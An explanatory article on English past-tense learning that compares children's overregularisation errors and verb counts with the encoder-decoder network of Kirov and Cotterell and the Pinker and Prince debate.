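# Learning the English past tense: how many verbs children and neural networks need before they add -ed to new ones

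## What English past tenses are and how learning is counted

Around their third birthday, English-speaking children begin to say "goed", "comed" and "breaked". They cannot have copied these forms from adults, who almost always say "went", "came" and "broke". Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, estimates that adults make such errors about once in 25,000 opportunities. The children have learned that many verbs take -ed, and they add it to verbs that do not. Researchers have noted these errors since they began studying child language. They have also used them to test computer models of learning since 1986, when the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to produce English past tenses.

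The errors show that children generalise, but not how they do it. Marcus points out that Rumelhart and McClelland's network also produced forms like "goed", although nobody had written a rule into it. Part of the argument since then has been about the number of verbs. A three-year-old knows at most a few hundred, while researchers have often trained networks on thousands. Whether this difference weakens the case for the networks depends on what researchers count and what they accept as evidence of learning.

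### Regular and irregular verbs

A regular verb forms its past tense by adding -ed, which is pronounced in one of three ways depending on the verb's last sound. After a t or d sound, the ending is a separate syllable, as in patted and padded. After any other voiceless consonant (a sound made without vibration in the throat, such as k, p, f or sh), it is pronounced t, as in walked. After any other voiced consonant or a vowel, it is pronounced d, as in hugged and showed. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, describe the choice as deterministic.

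Part of this pattern requires no extra learning. No English syllable ends in k plus d, so anyone who adds a t-like or d-like sound to walk ends up with t. After a vowel, either sound is possible (bowed and bout are both English words), so the learner has to know which one marks the past.

About 180 English verbs are irregular. *The Acquisition of Regular and Irregular Past Tense Forms* (Kuczaj, 1977) sorts them into five kinds, following the psychologist Dan Slobin. Some verbs change their vowel (bite, bit), some change the vowel and add a t or d (lose, lost), and some replace their last consonant with a t or d (make, made). Others stay the same (hurt, hurt), and a few change completely (go, went). Many irregular verbs also fall into families that sound alike, such as sing, ring, spring and drink, or grow, blow and throw (Prasada and Pinker, 1993, *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular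 Morphological Patterns*). A learner could therefore apply either an irregular pattern or the regular one to a new verb.

The list of irregular verbs is more or less closed, and nearly all new verbs are regular (googled, blogged). Keller, Mollica and colleagues suggest in their lecture slides, *A Neural Network Model of the Past Tense*, that an educated adult knows tens of thousands of regular verbs. That estimate looks high compared with the roughly 6,000 verbs of all kinds that Prasada and Pinker cite from a pocket dictionary.

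Short as it is, the irregular list holds the verbs people use most. The ten most frequent verbs in a standard word count of American English are all irregular, as Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, note. This makes it necessary to keep three units apart. A token is a single occurrence of a word, a type is a distinct word counted once, and a lemma is a verb counted once whatever its form. If a parent says "walk", "walks", "walked" and then "walked" again, the child hears four tokens, three types and one lemma. (Researchers are not strict about this. What Kirov and Cotterell call verb types are lemmas.)

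A program's score can depend heavily on whether we count each verb once or every time it is used. A program that adds -ed to every verb would be right on about 96 per cent of the 4,039 verbs that Kirov and Cotterell took from CELEX, a database of English words, because only 168 of them are irregular. But Marcus and colleagues found that regular verbs made up only about a quarter of the verb tokens in adults' talk to three children known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, so the same program would be wrong about three times in four on that talk.

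A pattern is productive if speakers apply it to words they have never met in that form, as adults did when they first said "faxed". Overregularisation is adding -ed to an irregular verb, as in "goed" or "feeled", or sometimes to its irregular past, as in "wented". The opposite error, over-irregularisation, is giving a verb an incorrect irregular past, such as "wope" for "wiped" or "wang" for "winged". Children make this error far less often, according to *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023). *Falling Through the Gaps* (2021) describes children's use of the regular rule on new words as categorical, so the past of "bling" is "blinged" even though the past of "sing" is "sang". Over-irregularisation does happen, however, and Keller and colleagues quote a child who said "I truck myself" for "tricked".

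Many children use an irregular form correctly for a while before they first get it wrong. They say *came* at first, then sometimes *comed* and sometimes *came*, then *came* again. Psychologists call this sequence U-shaped development. *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), a study of 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from 83 children, reports that the errors often follow a period of correct use.

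### The wug test

A child who says "walked" may be remembering the word, so Berko tested children with made-up words in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958). The experimenter shows the child a picture of a man swinging an object and reads out that the man knows how to rick, is ricking, and did the same thing yesterday. The text stops at "Yesterday he", and the child supplies the missing word. This is called the wug test after another card, which shows one bird-like animal, a wug, and then two of them.

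Berko gave the cards to children between four and seven and to twelve adults, whose answers she used as the standard of correctness. Of the children, 73 per cent said ricked. Only 33 per cent said motted and 31 per cent bodded, although 73 per cent could produce the real word melted, which has the same extra syllable. Most of the others left the verb unchanged ("yesterday he bod"). For spow, which ends in a vowel and so forces a choice between t and d, 52 per cent were correct. A child can evidently use the t and d endings correctly without yet extending the extra-syllable ending to new verbs, so even one test may give no single answer to whether the child has learned -ed.

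Children's answers can be hard to score. Some children answered that the man "was ricking", which correctly describes a past action but contains no -ed. Invented verbs also have no dictionary entry, so the researcher has to decide which answers are right. For gling, three-quarters of the adults said glang or glung. Berko accepted both the regular and the irregular answers, and 77 per cent of the children were scored as right, nearly all of them with glinged. If she had accepted only glang or glung, nearly all of the children would have failed.

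### What a network does with a verb

A neural network for the past tense is a program that uses arithmetic to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. In the simplest kind, the verb goes in as a pattern of numbers, with an input unit switched on for each feature of its sound. Links run from the input units to output units, which stand for features of the past tense. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the input unit affects the output unit. Each output unit adds up the weights on its links from the input units that are on, and switches on if the sum passes a threshold.

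Suppose two active inputs feed the unit for a final d, with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, and the threshold is 1. The sum is only 0.7, so the unit stays off and the network produces "hug" instead of "hugged". The training procedure compares this output with the correct form and raises both weights a little. After enough corrections, the sum passes 1 and the network adds the d. It now adds a d to "tug" as well, because "tug" shares most of its sounds with "hug", even though "tug" was not among its training verbs. Later networks have more layers and process a word sound by sound, but they also learn by comparing their answers with the correct ones and adjusting their weights.

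A network that gives the right past tenses for its training verbs may only have stored them, so researchers keep some verbs out of training and test on those. Kirov and Cotterell randomly split their 4,039 verbs into 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent for checks during development and 10 per cent for the final test. They trained for 100 epochs, or full passes through the training verbs. *Are we there yet?* (2019) instead trained its network on all 4,253 verbs in a similar list and tested it on invented ones, on the reasoning that an adult who takes a wug test also knows all the real verbs.

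Some held-out verbs are formed from verbs in the training set, so they are not entirely new to the network. Kirov and Cotterell's network correctly produced "retold" without training on "retell", but it had trained on "tell".

### Counting the verbs

How many verbs a learner needs before it has the rule depends on what is counted. For a child, the widest count includes every word the child knows, which Kodner and colleagues put at under a thousand for most three-year-olds. One can also count only the verbs, or only the verbs the child has heard in the past tense, since hearing "walk" doesn't teach a child about "walked". *How do we get there?* (2022) reports 411 different past-tense verbs, 69 of them irregular, in the recorded speech of eight children's parents, and calls the list too small to train a network from scratch. That figure pools eight families, so a single child may not have heard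 all 411, but recordings also catch only part of what parents say. Counts of tokens, which include every repetition of a word, are much larger. Kodner and colleagues estimate that children hear up to about ten million words of all kinds in a year.

Even the past-tense count may be too high. Rumelhart and McClelland supposed that a child can learn from hearing "walked" only if the child already knows "walk" and connects the two. Marcus and colleagues object that transcripts don't show when this happens, so researchers can only estimate the number of such learning episodes indirectly.

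The number of verbs a child knows also has to be estimated, because a recording contains only the verbs the child happened to say. The cumulative method counts a verb from the first month the child uses it and in every month after that, but it misses rare verbs that the child knows and has not yet said on tape. Marcus and colleagues also used a method that biologists use to count animals. If a child uses 50 verbs in one session and 50 in the next, and 10 of them occur in both, then each session presumably contains about a fifth of the child's verbs, and the total is about 250. Rare verbs recur less often, which lowers this simple estimate, so they used a refined version based on how many of five successive transcripts each verb appears in. Just before Sarah's first recorded overregularisation, the cumulative method gives 121 verbs and the refined one 193. For Adam the figures are 185 and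 218.

A network's learning is easier to count than a child's, but one still has to choose between counting different verbs and counting presentations. Kirov and Cotterell's network trained on 80 per cent of 4,039 verbs, or about 3,230. Over 100 epochs it received about 323,000 presentations, with every verb presented equally often. Children, by contrast, hear *went* far more often than *wiped*. Kirov and Cotterell defend the equal weighting by citing evidence that people generalise from the number of different words that show a pattern, regardless of how often each word occurs. The network may also have needed fewer verbs than the 3,230 it was given. To find out, one would have to retrain it on shorter and shorter lists until it no longer reliably added -ed to new verbs.

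### Deciding when a learner has the rule

A child's first overregularisation is an attractive criterion for learning because memory for adult speech cannot explain it, but it is hard to date. Recordings can easily miss a rare error, and the first one on tape may be doubtful. Sarah's earliest possible overregularisation may have been a mispronunciation of *heard*, and her first unambiguous one came five months later.

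The psychologist Roger Brown used a stricter standard and credited a child with an ending only once the child supplied it in 90 per cent of the places that required it. The two criteria can give different results for the same child. One of Kuczaj's subjects, M.Z., aged two and a half, put -ed on only 45 per cent of the regular verbs that needed it but was already overregularising. Kuczaj took this as a sign that 90 per cent may be too high a threshold.

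Networks are usually scored on verbs held out of training, and to get one right they must both choose the ending and reproduce the rest of the word. *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, which compares networks with a program that learns explicit rules, attributes most of the networks' errors on regular verbs to miscopying the stem, with sounds changed or dropped. A child who said *ricked* with a slightly wrong vowel would probably still get credit for the -ed. With irregular verbs, a network that was not trained on *throw* is marked wrong for producing *throwed*, even though a child might well do the same.

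An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a child knows 500 words, 100 of them verbs, and has heard 60 of those verbs in the past tense. Forty of the 60 are regular, and the child has heard each 5 times in the past tense, for a total of 200 tokens. The other 20 are irregular, and the child has heard each 40 times, for a total of 800. Regular verbs are two-thirds of the verbs heard in the past tense but only one-fifth of the past-tense tokens. At this point the child says "goed" for the first time. The child passes a wug test with "rick" some months later, and one with "mot" much later.

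| Criterion | Words known | Verbs known | Known verbs heard in the past tense | Past-tense tokens of those verbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First "goed" | 500 | 100 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Says "ricked" | 650 | 130 | 85 | 1,600 |
| Says "motted" | 1,500 | 300 | 220 | 8,000 |

This child needed 60 verbs, 300 verbs or 8,000 examples, depending on what is counted. A critic who compares the child's 60 verbs with a network's 323,000 presentations is comparing a number of verbs with a number of examples, and so is a defender who compares the child's 8,000 examples with the network's 3,230 verbs.

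Which number matters most also depends on how one thinks the past tense is learned. In the association view, a single network of graded connections produces both went and walked, so its errors should depend on the number and mix of verbs it has encountered. In the words-and-rules view, people remember irregular forms and build regular ones with a rule, which they apply whenever they can't recall a stored form. The linguist Charles Yang proposes that learners apply a rule to new words only if the number of exceptions stays below a limit, which depends on how many words the rule covers.

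## How many verbs children know when they start to say goed

A two-year-old learning English knows at most about 500 words of all kinds, and a three-year-old at most just over 1,000. *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (Belth, Payne and colleagues, 2021) takes these limits from earlier studies by the psychologist Larry Fenson and others, and notes that most children know considerably fewer words.

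Marcus and colleagues cite a 1927 list of the 1,003 words that kindergarten children used most often, of which 171, or 17 per cent, were verbs. If the share is the same for younger children, a child who knows 500 words knows about 85 verbs, and one who knows 1,000 words knows about 170. These estimates are rough because kindergarten children are older and a list of common words leaves out rare verbs. They fit fairly well with the refined estimates that Adam and Sarah each knew about 200 verbs shortly before their third birthdays.

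### The first errors

Some children start to overregularise well before they are three. Kuczaj recorded fourteen children, two at each half-year of age from two and a half to five and a half, for an hour a week over six weeks. He also recorded his son Abe from the age of two years and four months. All fifteen overregularised, including both of the two-and-a-half-year-olds. Since even the youngest had already begun, the study gives only an upper limit on the age at which they started. Belth and colleagues cite it to support the claim that all English-learning children use the past tense productively by three. That may well be true, but Kuczaj recorded only five of the fifteen at three or younger.

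Berko's wug test also doesn't show when children start overregularising, because the youngest children she tested were four and had probably been doing it for a year or more.

Researchers can date a child's first error, such as *goed*, only if the recordings begin before it. Roger Brown's recordings of Adam, Eve and Sarah begin early enough, and Marcus and colleagues counted the verbs in them. Each count below includes every verb the child had used in any form by the month before the first error.

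| Child | Age at first recorded error | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs | All verbs | Regular past forms said before the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eve | 1 year 8 months | 34 | 28 | 62 | 2 |
| Sarah | 2 years 10 months | 68 | 53 | 121 | 12 |
| Adam | 2 years 11 months | 117 | 68 | 185 | 31 |

Eve had a third as many verbs on tape as Adam, partly because her recordings began only two months before her first error, while his began eight months before his. But she was also more than a year younger, so she very likely did know fewer verbs. If every child must know a certain number of verbs before making this error, the data from these three children don't show what that number is.

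The last column is more surprising. Eve had said only two regular past forms on tape before she added -ed to an irregular verb, and so had a fourth child, Allison. Two others, Naomi and April, overregularised a few days before their first correct regular past form. Marcus and colleagues offer two explanations. Young children may find it hard to pronounce the consonants at the end of words like *walked*, so they could know many regular past forms without saying them. Or they may take a long time to notice the ending in their parents' speech, but then need only a few examples to start using it. The second explanation, which goes back to the psycholinguist Susan Ervin, would mean that children need very few verbs. Transcripts of children's speech aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

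Much fuller recordings exist for one child. Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, analysed 330 hours of a boy they call Brian talking with his mother between the ages of two and four. He first overregularised a verb at two years and five months. By the end of that month he had used at most six different regular verbs in the past tense on tape. His first error with *go* came five months later, in a month when he used 25 regular verbs and 20 irregular ones in the past tense on tape. He presumably used others when nobody was recording, since the tapes contain only 8 to 10 per cent of what he said.

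### What parents' speech can tell

The 411 past-tense verbs in *How do we get there?* come from the parents of eight much-studied children, including Adam, Eve and Sarah. Belth and colleagues extracted 1,494 past-tense verbs, 120 of them irregular, from English speech to children in CHILDES, the public archive of transcribed talk between children and adults. Researchers find more rare verbs when they pool more speech, so the longer list doesn't mean that some children hear three or four times as many verbs as others. Neither list shows what one child had heard by a given age.

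Parents' speech is a reasonable guide to which verbs a child will use often. Among Brian's irregular verbs, the number of past forms he said and the number his mother said had a correlation of 0.73 (1 is a perfect match). But how often she said a past form was a poor guide to whether he had learned it. She said the past tense of *know* 132 times on tape, and Brian's only recorded attempt at it was an error. Before he first got the past tense of *go* wrong, she had said *went* 1,040 times on tape and he had said it correctly 21 times.

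So the 411 verbs are best treated as a sample of what children hear. Rumelhart and McClelland supposed that a child learns from *walked* only after learning *walk*. If so, children can learn the past tense only from verbs they already know. Adam and Sarah each knew about 200 verbs when they began to overregularise, and they may have heard some of those only in the present tense. A network trained on 411 past-tense verbs has therefore probably had more different verbs to learn from than either child, although the children had heard the common ones hundreds or thousands of times.

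### How often children make the error

Marcus and colleagues found no stage in which children replace *went* with *goed* altogether, although textbooks used to describe one. Their 1990 report covers 69 children and 11,514 irregular past forms. Among the 25 children with transcripts of their own, the median child overregularised 2.5 per cent of irregular past forms. The 1992 monograph on the same study, *Overregularization in language acquisition*, covers somewhat more data and has the same main result.

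Only three of the 25 children had error rates above 8 per cent: Naomi (9 per cent), April (13 per cent) and Kuczaj's son Abe (23 per cent). Abe made 511 of the 804 errors in the collection. Without him, the rate for all the children's speech combined falls from 7.0 to 3.1 per cent.

An average taken over years could hide a short spell in which a child nearly always made the error. In an example from Marcus and colleagues, a child who is wrong 96 per cent of the time for one month and never in the other 28 averages 3.3 per cent. They therefore looked at each month separately. In their worst months, Adam reached 6 per cent, Sarah 12, Eve 21 and Abe 50. The errors also went on for years. Adam overregularised *feel* at two years and eleven months and again at five years and two months. First-graders in a separate sample made the error 2.8 per cent of the time, close to the rate for the preschool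 children.

Some children used irregular past forms correctly for a long time before their first error. Adam said 424 correctly before his first recorded error, and Sarah said 253. Marcus and colleagues calculated how likely such runs would be by luck if errors were always rare. If a child's chance of an error on each form is always p, the chance that the first n forms are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For Adam, p is 0.018 and n is 424. The chance is about 6 in 10,000 for Adam and 4 in 10,000 for Sarah, so both children almost certainly did start making errors more often.

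For the other three children with early enough recordings, the error-free runs are too short to show anything. Eve's was only eight forms long, and she had a 54 per cent chance of that even if her error rate had been constant. The textbook U-shaped curve therefore has firm support from two children in this study. Both got worse at verbs they had already used correctly. Adam, for example, had earlier produced the right form of 15 of the 23 verbs he later overregularised.

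Kuczaj's fourteen children do not fit this pattern well. Their average rate was about 21 per cent, and eight had rates above 26 per cent. Marcus and colleagues point out that Kuczaj had only 79 irregular past forms per child on average, and suggest that the small samples led to overestimates. But small samples should produce rates that are too low as well as too high, so sample size alone is a weak explanation for eight high rates out of fourteen.

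Children also overregularise more often when an experimenter asks them for the past tense. In one experiment that Marcus and colleagues cite, four-year-olds did so about 32 per cent of the time and nine-year-olds 5 per cent. The child hears the plain verb just before answering ("This is a girl who knows how to swing"), which may make it easier to add -ed to it. Abe's conversations give this some support. An adult had used the plain verb beforehand in 10.4 per cent of the cases where he made an error and 4.4 per cent of those where he got the same verb right, though the difference only just passes a lenient statistical test. A past-tense network always receives the plain verb as its input, so its error rate is easier to compare with children's answers in experiments than with their everyday speech.

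### What sparse recordings miss

Marcus and colleagues think children make these errors when they occasionally fail to recall an irregular form they already know. They take the low error rates as evidence that children strongly prefer the irregular form once they have learned it. Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, replies that the overall rate would be low even if children went through a period of frequent errors on every verb.

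Part of his argument is that the tapes contain little of a child's speech. Adam's recordings come to about 45 minutes a week. If Adam talked for 40 hours a week, the recordings hold about a fiftieth of what he said, and he may have used a verb 500 times if it occurs ten times on tape.

The other part is about common and rare verbs. Suppose a child gets a verb wrong a quarter of the time for the first 200 uses, and never again. The child will reach 200 uses in two weeks for a verb used 100 times a week, and in nearly two years for a verb used twice a week, making 50 errors on each. Over three years, though, the child says the common verb 15,600 times and the rare one 312 times, so the error rates are 0.3 per cent and 16 per cent. The rate for both verbs combined is 0.6 per cent, which obscures the high rate for the rare verb. A researcher who recorded one hour in every 40 would expect to catch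 about one error on each verb.

By Maratsos's count, as Maslen and colleagues report it, Adam's overall over-regularization rate was 3.6 per cent. But the rate averaged 54 per cent for the 22 of his 53 irregular verbs that occurred fewer than ten times in the transcripts.

Marcus and colleagues had left such verbs out of their analyses of individual verbs, because a verb that a child uses once on tape can only have a rate of 0 or 100 per cent. Maratsos answers, correctly, that the average of many verbs is more reliable than the figure for any one of them. He also considers whether Adam might not have learned the irregular forms of these verbs yet, but the rate was still high when he counted only what Adam said after first using the correct form. Even so, the 54 per cent is a rough estimate, because it comes from 22 verbs with no more than six recorded uses each.

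Maratsos relies most on Abe's recordings, which contain many more errors. Abe said *came* 19 times and overregularised *come* 54 times. With *say*, he was right 277 times and wrong three times. Marcus and colleagues call the month-by-month record of most of his verbs chaotic. Maratsos finds more order in it, since Abe made fewer errors on verbs he used often, and for several verbs the errors faded only after what must have been hundreds of uses. Abe was not a slow learner, as his grammar developed faster than average and he scored well on a vocabulary test.

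Maslen and colleagues' recordings of Brian are a good test of the argument because they contain roughly five times as much of the child's speech as the recordings of Adam. Brian's overall error rate was 7.8 per cent. When Maslen and colleagues excluded his uses of four verbs after he had stopped making errors on them, the rate rose to 9.6 per cent. His highest rate in any week of recordings was 43.5 per cent, just before he turned three.

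As Maratsos would expect, the error rate was higher for less common verbs. Brian's average rate was 23 per cent for verbs he used fewer than ten times on tape, about 14 per cent for those he used between 10 and 99 times, and under 2 per cent for the four he used most. But he kept making errors on some common verbs for a long time. He overregularised *come* for nearly a year, at a rate of 24 per cent, although his mother said *came* 898 times in the recordings.

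Brian is only one child, and his revised error rate of 9.6 per cent would have put him third among the 25 children in Marcus and colleagues' study. His recordings show that substantial error periods happen, but not how common they are. They also fit part of what Marcus and colleagues found, because even in his worst week Brian produced more correct forms than errors across all his irregular verbs. Errors could still outnumber correct forms for a single verb. Brian got *throw* wrong nine times out of twelve, and Sarah got it wrong seven times out of ten.

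### What the percentages are percentages of

Researchers have divided the errors by different totals, and this accounts for some of the disagreement.

| Source | Errors as a share of | Irregular verbs left out | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuczaj, 14 children | All places that call for an irregular past, even if the child used the plain verb | *be*, *do*, *have*, according to Maratsos (verbs like *put* are counted) | 21% on average |
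| Marcus and colleagues, 25 children | Irregular past forms, right or wrong | For most children, verbs like *put* and those that double as auxiliaries (*be*, *do*, *have*) | 2.5% for the median child |
| Maratsos, Adam only | Irregular past forms, right or wrong | Verbs like *put*; *be*, *do*, *have*, *get* | 3.6% |
| Maslen and colleagues, Brian only | Irregular past forms, right or wrong | Verbs like *put*; *be*, *do*, *have*, *get* | 7.8% |

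Young children often use the plain verb for the past, as in "yesterday I go". Kuczaj counted these cases in his total, but Marcus and colleagues left them out because they held that a child who says "go" has not tried to form a past tense. Kuczaj's subject M.Z., at two and a half, used the correct irregular form in 58.4 per cent of the places that needed one, overregularised in 5.3 per cent, and used the plain verb in the rest. M.Z.'s error rate is therefore 5.3 per cent by Kuczaj's method and about 8 per cent (5.3 divided by 63.7) by Marcus and colleagues' method. Leaving out plain verbs can only raise Kuczaj's figures, so the difference in method does not explain why his children's rates were so much higher than those Marcus and colleagues found.

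The rate also depends on which verbs are counted. *Put* has the same form in the present and the past, so a child who says "I put it there" about yesterday may have used the past tense or left the verb unmarked. *Got* is a problem because "I got a ball" often means "I have a ball". Marcus and colleagues included *put*, *got* and the main-verb uses of *be*, *do* and *have*, and found a rate of 1.8 per cent for Adam. Maratsos left all of these out and found a rate twice as high.

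Brian's overregularisation rates of 7.8 and 9.6 per cent are shares of his irregular past forms only. If we include the 750 regular past forms he also said on tape, his 107 errors are about 5 per cent of the total. Belth and colleagues, however, write that children overregularise 8 to 10 per cent of all past-tense forms, citing Maratsos and also Maslen and colleagues.

Together, these rates suggest that a network that behaves like a child should make few errors on the most common irregular verbs and many more on the rarer ones, and should still make some errors long after it first produces the correct forms. No single rate is the right target for a network, and an overall score of 97 per cent correct would not show whether its errors follow this pattern.

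### Errors in the other direction

In *Weird past tense forms*, Xu and Pinker (1995) searched 20,000 past-tense and participle uses from nine children in CHILDES for incorrect irregular forms such as *wope* and *brang*. Belth and colleagues give the rate of these errors as 0.2 per cent. Because the search included participles, this rate is not strictly comparable with those for *goed*, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

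Berko's test supports the same conclusion. By Belth and colleagues' count, only one of the 86 children she tested said *glang* as the past of *gling*, whereas most of the adults chose *glang* or *glung*. A network that often produces *glang* would therefore resemble the adults much more than the children.

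## Encoder-decoder networks and the reply to Pinker and Prince

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince argued that Rumelhart and McClelland's network was wrong as an account of how children learn the past tense. By their estimate, it got only about two-thirds of English verbs right, and it made some errors that people hardly ever make. The critique persuaded many linguists and cognitive scientists to give up on neural networks as models of language. Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell tried again with an encoder-decoder network, a design engineers had developed for machine translation.

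Their 2018 paper is the modern version of the association view, but they are cautious about what it shows. They set aside the question of whether the network has rules, and they say they can't tell whether it processes regular and irregular verbs separately.

### How the network turns one string of sounds into another

The 1986 network had a fixed set of units that were either on or off, which is an awkward way to represent a word, because words vary in length and their sounds come in an order. Rumelhart and McClelland got round this by breaking each word into overlapping groups of three sounds. With # for the edge of a word, *cat* becomes #ca, cat and at#. (To save units, the network actually used groups of three sound features.)

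In this coding, *slit* and *silt* have no group of three in common, so the coding doesn't capture how alike they sound. Pinker and Prince also cite two words from the Australian language Oykangand, *albal* ("straight") and *albalbal* ("ramrod straight"), which contain exactly the same groups, so the network receives the same input for both. The output was also hard to interpret, because the active units almost never spelled out a word exactly. In some tests the program only had to choose from a short list, such as *break*, *broke*, *breaked* and *broked*.

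An encoder-decoder network takes in a word one sound at a time. It represents each English sound as a list of 300 numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts. The first half of the network, the encoder, goes through the word in both directions and computes a new set of numbers for each position, based on the sound at that position and the sounds around it.

The second half, the decoder, writes the past tense one sound at a time. Before each sound, it gives every position in the input word a weight and takes the weighted average of the encoder's numbers, a step called attention. The average is c = Σ αₖhₖ, where hₖ stands for the encoder's numbers at position k and αₖ for the weight on that position. While writing the first sound of *walked*, the network can put most of the weight on the w of *walk*. Once it has copied the stem, it can put the weight on the k, which determines that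 the ending is t.

The decoder uses this average and what it has written so far to assign a probability to every possible next sound and to a marker that ends the word. The probability of a whole word is the product of the probabilities of its sounds and its end marker. For example, if the network is given *hug* and assigns probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90 to the sounds h, u, g and d, and 0.99 to the end marker, the probability of *hugged* is about 0.86. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct past tense. To answer a test item, the network keeps the twelve most probable partial words at each step and picks the most probable complete one.

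This design solves the coding problems. The encoder keeps the sounds in order, so *albal* and *albalbal* get different representations. *Slit* and *silt* use the same four embeddings. The decoder writes out a complete word without a list of candidates.

The network seems to learn which sounds are voiced without being given that information. *Are we there yet?* examined a trained network's numbers for each sound and found that they formed three groups, matching the three pronunciations of -ed. Only h was in the wrong group, and no English word ends in that sound.

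### How accurate it was

Kirov and Cotterell randomly split their 4,039 CELEX verbs, 168 of them irregular, into about 3,230 for training and about 404 each for development and the final test. For comparison, they trained a program by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that learns explicit rules and, unlike the network, starts with a description of each sound's features.

| Percentage correct | Regular: training | Regular: development | Regular: test | Irregular: training | Irregular: development | Irregular: test | All test verbs |
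| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, past tense only | 99.9 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 53.3 | 28.6 | 95.1 |
| Network, four inflections | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 33.3 | 28.6 | 95.1 |
| Rule-learning program | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |

The network's clearest advantage over the rule-learning program is on the irregular verbs it trained on. It learned nearly all of them, while the program's preferred answer was never an irregular form. Across all the test verbs, the two differ by only 0.6 points, or two or three verbs, which is not statistically significant.

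The scores on held-out irregular verbs are less informative than they seem. The test set contains only about 20 of these verbs, so each one changes the score by about five percentage points. Kirov and Cotterell list five that the network got right, and three of these (*retold*, *partook* and *withdrew*) are prefixed forms of verbs in the training set. The other two are *slung*, which resembles *flung* and *clung*, and *forsook*, which resembles *took*. All the network's errors on irregular verbs were overregularisations.

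The network's few errors on held-out regular verbs included *drooled* for *drawled* and *thun* for *thinned*. The paper describes these as changes to a single vowel, but *thun* looks very much like an over-irregularisation modelled on *spun*. Such errors were rare, with one among roughly 770 held-out regular verbs, but the network produces irregular forms of invented verbs more often than people do.

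Other researchers have confirmed the training scores. *Are we there yet?* reports an average of 99.8 per cent over ten networks trained on the same verbs. The highest possible score was 99.85 per cent, because some verbs sound alike but have different past tenses (*write* and *right*) and others have two past tenses.

The held-out scores are less settled. *Falling Through the Gaps* (2021) reports that a network of the same design scored only 80.2 per cent on 500 test verbs. But that network scored 98.2 per cent on its 500 development verbs, and chance alone can hardly explain such a gap between two held-out samples, so the lower score is weak evidence against the design. A Transformer, a newer kind of network, scored 94.0 per cent on the same test. Transformers had by then overtaken the older design in most language tasks, so the 2018 results describe a design that was out of date three years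 later.

### Training on several inflections at once

The choice between t, d and an extra syllable is part of a wider pattern in English. The -s ending on verbs varies in much the same way in *hits*, *sheds* and *chooses*, and so do the plural and possessive endings. Pinker and Prince objected that if a separate network handled each ending, English speakers would have to learn the same pattern about ten times.

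Kirov and Cotterell therefore trained one network on four forms of each verb: the past tense, the past participle, the -ing form and the -s form. A marker added to the verb indicated which form to produce, so the network had to produce *took* from *take* with one marker and *taken* with another. Its final accuracy on the past tense was no higher than the first network's, but it reached that accuracy in fewer epochs. They conclude that the network applies what it learns from one ending to the others.

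That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. With four forms per verb, each epoch contains four times as many examples, all of which train the network to copy stems. The past participle of a regular verb is also identical to its past tense, so the network was trained on *walked* twice per epoch. A better test of whether the network shares the voicing pattern between the past tense and the -s form would be to train it on those two forms alone, keeping the number of examples constant.

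The four-form experiment also required training data that children don't get. Payne (2025), in *Are Neural Networks Good Linguistic Models?*, estimates that a child would have to encounter more than 15,000 verbs to hear 3,500 of them in every form. This is a fair objection to that experiment, but the main experiment used only the past tense.

### Which objections remain

The complaints about coding don't apply to the 2018 network, and it learned the past tense accurately, which critics had said networks couldn't do. It also never added -ed to an irregular past tense, as in *ated*. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from having more data, however, because Rumelhart and McClelland trained their network on 420 verbs, about an eighth as many as the 2018 network was trained on.

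Pinker and Prince also argued that a network which links particular sounds to particular endings does not represent stems, and so might fail on a verb unlike those it was trained on. The held-out scores partly answer this objection, since the network had to reproduce hundreds of stems that were not in its training data, but those stems were made of familiar sounds. If *Bach* were a verb, an English speaker who pronounces its final sound as Germans do would add a t sound to form the past tense, because the final sound is voiceless. A network that learns each sound separately has no basis for choosing that ending if the final sound was missing from its training data.

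Kirov and Cotterell also concede that their network, like the old one, can't give *write* and *right* different past tenses, because it receives only the sounds. They suggest adding a marker to tell such verbs apart. That would work for *write* and *right*, but less obviously for verbs made from nouns, such as the baseball verb *fly out*, whose past tense is *flied out* rather than *flew out*. Pinker and Prince maintain that speakers make such verbs regular after hearing almost no relevant examples as children, whereas a network has to learn from examples what a marker means.

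The other concession concerns patterns that no human language uses, such as forming the past tense by saying the verb backwards, so that *brag* becomes *garb*. The 1986 network could learn this as easily as leaving a verb unchanged. An encoder-decoder network could probably learn it too, though perhaps more slowly, but the 2018 paper doesn't test this.

Even a perfect score would not settle the main dispute. In *Pinker & Prince Reply (long version)*, posted to an online discussion group, Pinker and Prince (1988) write that they were asking how children actually learn the past tense, and never claimed that networks could not learn it in principle. But their original paper went further, saying that many of the network's failures could be fixed only by borrowing from rule-based theories. The 2018 results count against that claim, unless reading a word as an ordered string of sounds is itself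 such a borrowing.

### Does the network go through a U-shaped phase?

Rumelhart and McClelland's network got worse at irregular verbs before it got better, but only because they switched its training list from 80 per cent irregular verbs to 80 per cent regular ones. Kirov and Cotterell kept the list the same throughout. Their network showed no clear dip in accuracy for irregular verbs as a group, but it switched repeatedly between right and wrong answers on some individual verbs. They call this a micro U-shape, a term they take from the psychologists Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman.

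| Verb | The network's answer, with the epoch in brackets |
| --- | --- |
| cling | clinged (5), clung (11), cling (13), clinged (14), clung (18), clinged (21), clung (28) |
| mislead | misleaded (8), misled (19), misleaded (24), misled (29), misleaded (30), misled (41) |
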